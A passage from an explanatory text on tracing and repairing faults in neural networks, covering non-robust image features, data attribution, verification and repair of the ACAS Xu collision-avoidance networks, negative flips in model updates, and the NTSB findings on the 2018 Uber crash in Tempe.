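4. They recorded the new class as the correct one. To a person, the result was a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true classes.

They repeated the experiment on a selection of classes from ImageNet, a larger collection.

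| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because the labels in that training set contradicted what a person would see in the pictures. A network that learned the visible content would call ordinary dogs "cat" and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the second network must have learned patterns from the tiny alterations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their true class.

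An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and invisible. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that each number is on average 0.005 above some midpoint in pictures of dogs and 0.005 below it in pictures of cats, and that the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see so small a difference. But the average of all 3,072 numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√3072, or about 0.0018, so a classifier that checked whether this average was above the midpoint would be right 99.7% of the time. If someone darkened every number in a dog picture by 0.01, the classifier would call it a cat, and a person would still see the same dog. (Real photographs are less simple, because neighbouring pixels vary together.)

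Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns for two classes, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A pattern is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the class on average, so that

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

and it is non-robust if the worst small alteration *δ* reverses this, so that

E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] < 0

In the invented example, *f* is the average brightness minus the midpoint. The first quantity is 0.005, and the second is −0.005 if alterations of up to 0.01 are allowed.

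The experiment is relevant to the picture of the civilian truck, even though nobody altered that picture, because it indicates that some of the evidence a network uses on ordinary pictures means nothing to people. If a truck happens to have a real but invisible pattern that usually goes with military vehicles, the network will use the pattern as evidence for the wrong class even though its code is correct. A doctor may be misled in the same way by a symptom that usually indicates a different disease.

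A companion experiment suggests that the data matter as much as the training program. Ilyas and colleagues built another version of the training set that kept mainly the patterns used by a network trained to resist small alterations. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and much harder to mislead than usual. The training procedure was the same, so it probably can't explain on its own why networks are usually easier to mislead.

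### Bugs, features or artefacts

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published a set of replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether faint visible cues had slipped into the altered pictures. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only patterns that survive small alterations. After training on the randomly relabelled set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs, so visible cues explain some of the 63.3% result. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the fixed-rule set is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% result.

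Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations were unnecessary. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, each labeled with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and that the second network partly recovers what the first had learned.

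Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this supports their view, because the second network could not have done well unless the first one's mistakes came from useful patterns. In their example, a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this image with the label "frog" will learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. The truck on the dirt road would be the same kind of mistake.

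Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered pictures in a way that misled one particular network but almost no others. Only 0.8% of his alterations also misled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of those made with the standard method. He then repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with both kinds of alteration.

| Alterations in the training pictures | Right about ordinary photographs | Gave the shifted label that the training pictures suggested to people |
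|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran altered pictures of dogs in ways that exploited quirks of a single network, and he calls these quirks bugs. The alterations contained nothing useful about real cats, so a network trained on the pictures learned to call dogs "cat", as a person would have.

Nakkiran also built a case in which the cause is easy to find. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones. He added a little random noise to the pixels and gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the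 network was robust. An engineer could record either the wrong labels or the excessive training as the fault, and correct either.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant only that removing the adversarial examples that are bugs would leave those that rest on useful patterns. Nakkiran agrees that both kinds exist, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Researchers have since proposed other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has separate units for, so the patterns overlap.

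Based on the exchange, one test for the truck is to compare several networks with different seeds and structures. If they all classify it as a military vehicle, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training pictures. If only one does, the cause is more likely specific to that network. The test is not conclusive, because a mistake in a shared training program would also affect them all.

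In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that some of the patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts are regular effects that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn does not change. Once people understand this Doppler effect, they can use it to measure speed instead of drawing a false conclusion about the horn.

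Buckner's closest comparison comes from signal processing. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong level, so it could help someone time a heartbeat but cause harm if they used its voltage to set a pacemaker. Buckner thinks the patterns that a network finds and people can't see may be similar, and that we should find out where they come from before trusting or discarding them.

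The networks in these experiments were built and trained in broadly similar ways, so they could share an artefact even if their structures differ, just as two cameras of different makes can both show lens flare. This weakens the objection that the patterns cannot all be artefacts of one design because many of them mislead networks with different structures. Buckner suggests applying many different methods to the same data and giving more credence to patterns that appear in all of them. He also admits that "artefact" is hard to define, because an effect that is unwanted for one purpose may be useful for another.

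His account helps an investigator because engineers can sometimes change what causes an artefact. Image-generating networks, for example, used to produce faint checkerboard patterns until researchers traced these to one operation in the network's design and replaced it. If the invisible pattern that led to the truck's label also came from a design choice, the investigator could name that choice as the fault, even though the pattern had predicted the class well in training.

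### Tracing one wrong label to training pictures

Researchers use data attribution to try to identify the training examples behind a particular output. The method estimates how the output would change if some examples had been missing. Researchers could measure this directly by removing an example and retraining the network, but doing so for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs would mean training 50,000 networks.

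Most methods use a shortcut in the calculation. They give each training example *i* a weight *wᵢ*, which multiplies its loss during training (these are separate from the network's own weights). Normally every *wᵢ* is 1, and removing an example means setting it to 0. If *f* is the network's loss on the picture in question, then for small changes

*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*)(*wᵢ* − 1)

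The slope ∂*f*/∂*wᵢ* is called the influence of example *i*. The truck had a loss of 1.35 because its share for "civilian truck" was 0.26. If one training picture has an influence of 0.02, removing it should lower the loss to 1.33, which is too little to correct the label. Removing 50 such pictures should lower the loss to 0.35, which means a share of about 0.70 and a correct label. The 50 pictures would be responsible for the misclassification together, rather than any one of them alone.

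The slopes are hard to calculate for neural networks, and until recently the estimates were poor. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated them exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. To check the results, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, retrained the network, and measured its loss on test photographs. The correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For one test photograph, the calculation took three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

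Ilyas and Engstrom keep the initial weights and the order of the pictures fixed, so their method predicts how this particular network would have turned out with different data, which comparing batches of retrained networks cannot do. But to use the method on the drone, the investigator would need a training run that can be repeated exactly, and many developers may not have kept the necessary records. The predictions also get worse as more data are removed, and some training procedures need changes before the method works on them. The test with random samples is also easier than the investigator's task, which is to predict what happens without the most influential pictures. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) includes a test of this harder task, in which the researchers remove the top-ranked examples and see how the predictions change.

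For language models the results are less clear. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and checked whether a model trained without them lost the corresponding ability. They then tested whether three attribution methods that need less compute picked out those sentences when applied to a model trained on all the data. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons conflict, because a simple search for matching words does better than the influence-style methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

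### Why an influential example need not be a fault

Even a perfect attribution would find a cause, which may or may not be a fault. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) illustrates the difference with a simpler model than a neural network. The model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, based on records of about 20,000 patients. Only 24 were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

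The researchers picked one of these children and calculated how much each training record influenced that child's classification. The four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential record. Inspecting the model's weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 items of information about each patient had a larger weight than the one that marked the patient as a child.

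All four records were correct. The fault was the deletion of the other 20 records, which no attribution method could have listed because they were no longer in the training data. An engineer who treated the ranking as a list of faults might delete the records of the three children who had returned to hospital. That could improve the predictions for most children, but the model would then have no example of a child who returned.

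Sometimes the influential examples are faulty. In another experiment, Koh and Liang mislabeled 10% of the emails in a spam collection. They found the wrong labels faster by starting with the most influential emails than by checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss. But a person still had to read each email to decide whether its label was wrong.

Suppose the investigator in the truck case obtains a list of the 50 most influential pictures, and all of them are labelled as military trucks and show dirt roads. If some of the trucks are really civilian, an engineer can correct their labels. If every label is right, deleting the pictures might make the network classify this one truck correctly, but make it worse at recognising military trucks. It would be better to add pictures of civilian trucks on dirt roads, which are not on the list because nobody collected them.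 The investigator would have to notice that the 50 pictures all show dirt roads to know that pictures of civilian trucks there were needed.

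## A collision-avoidance network whose wrong outputs were proved and repaired

The investigator in the truck case has no written rule for how the network should label each picture. Specifying what a network should do is much easier when its inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers already have a good answer for most of them, as with the research networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers found an input on which one of these networks broke a written rule, and other researchers later changed its weights so that it broke the rule far less often.

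### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft and used the model to calculate a table of scores for each advisory in a very large number of situations. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the size of the thinned table as over 2 gigabytes, when older avionics could handle about 120 megabytes.

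They trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

The researchers could compare the networks with the table they copy. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks led to more near mid-air collisions than the table did. One reason was a penalty in the table that lowered the score for "clear of conflict" if the system had already issued a turn and the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The score changed suddenly where the penalty began, but the networks are continuous functions and smoothed out the change. The researchers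 removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' outputs instead. They then changed the training to allow for some adjustments that the system makes to the scores during operation.

| Source of the advisories | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 4.8% |
| Penalty applied separately | 156 | 4.4% |
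| Training also allows for the adjustments | 145 | 3.1% |

This is close to how developers correct ordinary software. The engineers could name each cause, and near-collisions fell after each change. The final networks still disagreed with the table in places, but the table's output was not always better. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did and so avoided a near-collision. The table is therefore a useful reference, but an output that differs from it is not necessarily wrong.

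### How Reluplex proves or disproves a rule

Simulations cover only some of the possible inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a tool that checks whether a property holds for every input in a given range. They also listed ten properties that an early prototype of the 45 networks should have. The eighth property concerns the network used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and 100 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation. If the other aircraft is behind and to the right and flying in nearly the same direction, the network should output "clear of conflict" or "weak left".

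In this prototype the lowest score marks the best advisory. Let *C*, *WL*, *WR*, *SL* and *SR* be the scores for "clear of conflict" and the four turns. Let *ρ* be the distance in feet, *θ* the direction of the other aircraft and *ψ* its relative heading, both in radians, and let the two speeds *v* be in feet per second. The property is that whenever

0 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ *θ* ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ *ψ* ≤ 0.1 and both *v* are between 600 and 1,200,

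the scores satisfy

min(*C*, *WL*) ≤ min(*WR*, *SL*, *SR*).

To check this, Reluplex searches the ranges for an input that breaks the inequality. Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could find such an input or show that none exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

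A network with two units shows what a proof looks like. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 2, and its output is

*y* = −max(0, *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1).

Suppose the rule is that *y* must never fall below −1. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit is off and *y* = −*x*, which is never below −1. If *x* is greater than 1, the second unit is on and *y* = −1. The rule holds in both cases, so we have proved it for infinitely many inputs. If the rule were that *y* must never fall below −0.8, *x* = 0.9 would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

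Reluplex avoids most of the combinations. It begins with provisional values that may contradict one another and corrects the contradictions one at a time. Only when it has corrected the same unit five times does it consider "on" and "off" as separate cases. It also works out limits on each unit's sum, which may show that the unit can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, these limits settled all the others. If the search reaches a consistent set of values that breaks the rule, it has found a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. (The tool rounds its numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues do not consider its proofs fully guaranteed.)

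| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
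| The right advisory in one particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" in the situation described above | 1 | Counterexample |

### Whether a counterexample shows a failure

The 35 networks that violated the second property did not need correcting. They strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, "clear of conflict" may get the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away. This behaviour was judged acceptable, which means the property was too strict.

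Reluplex took about 11 hours to find a counterexample to the eighth property. On that counterexample, the network also disagreed with the table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues concluded that the network needed retraining.

A counterexample proves that a network and a rule conflict, and a person then has to decide which to change. For the eighth property, the network's output conflicted with both the rule and the table. This is a failure in the full sense that Avižienis and colleagues give the word, because the service departed from what engineers had required. It was probably not very dangerous, since the aircraft still had 100 seconds of vertical separation and the most likely result was an unnecessary turn.

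Even so, no single weight was the fault. The network has 13,350 weights, and most of them help to score advisories in many situations. GAO's staff could compare the Patriot's stored value for a tenth with the true value, but nobody intended a particular weight in this network to be 0.3 rather than 0.4. The most an investigator could say is that the weights together approximate the table badly in this region. In the truck case, an entry like that was informative only if an engineer could adjust the weights without making the network worse at anything else. Researchers have tried to make such an adjustment to this network.

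### Repair by changing one layer

Katz and colleagues proposed retraining, but retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, and developers may no longer have the original data. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change to one layer that makes the network correct on a given list of inputs.

In the two-unit network, for example, *y* is currently −0.5 for *x* = 0.5 and −1 for *x* = 1.5. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. We can change the weight in the first unit by *a*, the weight in the second by *b*, and the constant in the second by *c*. But *b* and *c* also affect when the second unit switches on, which makes the repair harder because the output does not change smoothly as we vary them.

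Sotoudeh and Thakur get round this by keeping two copies of the network. The old copy decides which units are on, and the new copy calculates the values. The outputs then depend on the changes in a simple way:

*y*(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5*a*

*y*(1.5) = −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c*

Standard software can efficiently find the changes with the smallest total size that keep both outputs within their limits, because this problem is a linear program. The answer is *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

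If the program has a solution, the repaired network will be correct on every listed input. If it has none, no change to that layer of the two-copy network can make it correct on all of them. The method also covers infinite sets of inputs, such as all points on a line or a flat surface. The output is linear wherever the same units stay on, so checking the corners of each such region is enough.

Sotoudeh and Thakur could not repair the collision-avoidance network over the whole region of the eighth property, because the region has five dimensions and their method of dividing up the inputs worked only in two. Instead, they chose ten two-dimensional slices through the region, each containing violations, and repaired those in 21 seconds. They could repair only the last layer, because the linear program had no solution for any other layer. They then tested the repaired network on points outside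 the ten slices and compared the result with fine-tuning, which trains the existing network further on the problem inputs.

| Test points outside the repaired slices | Wrong before | Wrong after the repair | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,466 points that had broken the rule | 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| 5,466 points that had satisfied it | 0 | 0 | 650 |

The repair therefore made nothing worse on the points tested. Changing the weights removed nearly all the violations, which is good evidence that "the weights of this network" was an informative cause to record. But the repaired network still broke the rule at 290 of the test points, so the eighth property remained false for it. This would matter to anyone trying to close a hazard record, because the wrong advisory was rarer but could still occur.

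### Ten layers that could each be repaired

Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs in nine classes, but only 18.6% of a collection of difficult ones. It labelled a fox squirrel in one of the difficult photographs as a sea lion, with 99% confidence. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately and measured how much accuracy the network lost on ordinary photographs.

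| Difficult photographs to correct | Layers that could be repaired | Accuracy lost, best layer | Accuracy lost, worst layer | Accuracy lost with fine-tuning (better of two settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 points | 39.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 points | 40.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 points | 51.4 points | 11.1 points |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 points | 58.8 points | 13.4 points |

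Every repair in the table corrects all the listed photographs with the smallest possible change to the layer it modifies. Yet some of these repairs ruined the network for ordinary use. Even a small change to the weights may greatly alter the network's behaviour, particularly in an early layer, because its outputs pass through all the later ones.

A repair that guarantees correct outputs on the listed inputs can still be less accurate on other inputs than fine-tuning. In a third experiment, a network that read handwritten digits classified only 19.5% of foggy ones correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired its last layer so that it classified 100 digits correctly at every fog density from clear to a fixed maximum. The repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clear ones by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on foggy digits to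 79.5% and lowered it on clear ones by only 3.2 points, but it guaranteed nothing about the fog densities in between. With badly chosen settings, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points.

If a fault is any place where a change would correct the output, then with up to 400 photographs SqueezeNet had the same fault in ten places. The search for repairs to training programs met a similar difficulty when it found 291 alternatives for one program. Even a single layer can have more than one repair. In the two-unit network, we could leave the second unit's weight alone and add 1.7 to its constant. Together with *a* = 0.6, this gives the same −0.8 and −0.2. The two repairs differ on inputs that nobody listed, such as *x* = 2, where the first gives about 0.07 and the second gives −0.5.

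The best layer to repair may not be where the fault is located. In the collision-avoidance network, the last layer was the only one where a single-layer change could satisfy all the constraints. An engineer can use that to decide where to intervene, but it is little evidence of where training went wrong. In SqueezeNet, the best layer also depends on what else we want to preserve, and it might be different for someone who cared about a different set of ordinary photographs. It seems more accurate to say that the network as a whole had a fault relative to the rule, and that engineers could correct it in several places, some much better than others.

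### Where a language model stores a fact

Finding where a network computes something might still help an engineer decide where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers.

The researchers located facts with a method called causal tracing. The model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the continuation of "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered. Layers that restore much of the probability seem to carry the fact.

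For 652 facts that the model knew, they next tried to replace the right answer with a wrong one by editing a single layer, and repeated this at several layers. The edits did not work best in the layers that tracing identified as carrying the fact, as would be expected if tracing shows where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there.

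This result may partly reflect how well the editing method worked. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

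They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing could then correctly identify where the model stores a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it. They tested only short factual sentences and two fairly small models, so the result may not extend to image classifiers. But it gives the truck investigator reason for caution, since even a convincing demonstration that one layer produced the "military vehicle" score would not show that engineers should correct that layer.

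### New mistakes in a better network

Developers often replace a network with a new one, as Katz and colleagues proposed to do after the counterexample. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured what happens to individual images. They call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. For *N* test images, the negative flip rate is

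NFR = (number of images that are right in the old network and wrong in the new one) / *N*.

They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and compared old and new versions in several kinds of update.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
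| Twice as many training pictures per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

The larger network is better on average. Out of 10,000 images, it corrects about 928 of the old network's mistakes and makes about 489 new ones. A developer who looked only at the error rate would see about 439 fewer mistakes and might not notice the new ones. Yan and colleagues found that starting the new training from the old weights does not prevent these negative flips.

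A new network for the drone might label the truck correctly but start to mislabel an ambulance that the old one had always recognised. If the drone's users had learned to trust its ambulance labels, the update could make them less safe in that respect, even though every average had improved. The new mistakes are also hard to predict. Yan and colleagues found that images were more likely to flip when networks were uncertain about them, but uncertainty did not clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. According to *ELODI* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, negative flips typically include mistakes that the new network makes with high confidence.

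Developers can reduce the number of negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the old network's scores, and made it larger for images that the old network had classified correctly. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised the new network's error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%. Averaging the scores of 16 networks, both before and after the update, reduced negative flips to 1.64% and also lowered the error rate, but it multiplied the computing needed by 16, which may be too much for a drone. Updates can also make a model less robust on particular inputs, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes.

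Among 5,466 test points, the repaired collision-avoidance network got none wrong that the original had got right, so a repair need not introduce new mistakes. But the network had only about 13,000 weights and a precise rule to satisfy, and the engineers could tell for any input whether it did.

### What researchers can verify in 2026

Verification tools have advanced a good deal since Reluplex, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later the field had grown to 13 tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, still combines limits on each unit with splitting into cases, but runs much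 of its computation on graphics processors.

The 2026 problems still include the collision-avoidance networks. The largest network whose size the organisers give is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as the network that broke the eighth property. Each VGG-16 problem is to determine whether slight changes to certain pixels in one photograph could change the label, so a tool that solves it has not verified the network in general. The problems range from allowing a change to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values.

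Most of the rules for image classifiers are of this kind. For the truck, such a rule would require every picture almost identical to this one to get the label "civilian truck". Engineers could check it, and a counterexample would be as definite as the one for the eighth property. But the rule would not cover the same truck seen from another side, and someone would have to supply the correct label first. A network can also keep the same label when a picture changes slightly and still be inaccurate. The two small vision transformers in the 2026 set correctly classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

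General rules about a network's behaviour are easier to write when its inputs are physical quantities. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the rules for these networks have the same form as the eighth property, requiring the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the sensor readings are within specified ranges. Other problems in the set concern the stability of a simulated quadrotor and the limits of an electricity grid.

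Rounding errors are a difficulty here too, as they were for the Patriot's clock. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule's limits by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could prove a rule, another could disprove it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly, and ran every counterexample through the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input extremely close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on how a computer rounds.

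One problem in the 2026 set suggests how engineers might write a broader rule for pictures. In it, a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The researchers attached a second network that generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so they could state the rule in terms of position and heading instead of pixels. Engineers could try the same for the drone, with a generator that draws civilian trucks from any height and angle. A proof would then cover every truck the generator can draw, but a real truck that looks different from all of them could still get the wrong label.

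## The fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

A neural network will still mislabel some objects no matter how thoroughly engineers verify or repair it, and the harm then depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it changed its label for her several times and never settled on "pedestrian".

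The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### How a label became a predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected the objects around it. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

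NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex, explains how the software then predicted where the object would go. It used the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the SUV's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no set goal, but the software might predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough.

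Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | SUV's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
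| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

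(The small loss of speed before the alert came from a right turn that the SUV had already planned.)

The woman's movement was fairly easy to predict. She covered about 10 feet in the first 1.7 seconds and then crossed a 13.6-foot-wide lane in about 2.4 seconds, so she was walking at a nearly constant 6 feet per second. A straight line through her first few positions would have put her in the SUV's lane, regardless of how the software classified her. The NTSB calculated that 3.9 seconds before impact, a driver could still have waited up to 1.9 seconds before braking fully and stopped short of her.

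Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history might not have been enough, though. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her label had lasted long enough for the software to use a little of that history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over in that time but got no alert. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The one-sensor example involved the same trade-off.

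If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

When the suppression began, the SUV was about 21 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, so full braking at that moment might just have been enough. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 35 mph.

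The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and varying the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

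In that simulation, the Volvo system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. A car could therefore have misclassified her for more than four seconds and still had a good chance of saving her if it had then braked promptly and hard.

### The causes that NTSB named

NTSB gave as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. She had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The contributing factors were:

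- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. NTSB traced all of these to a poor safety culture.
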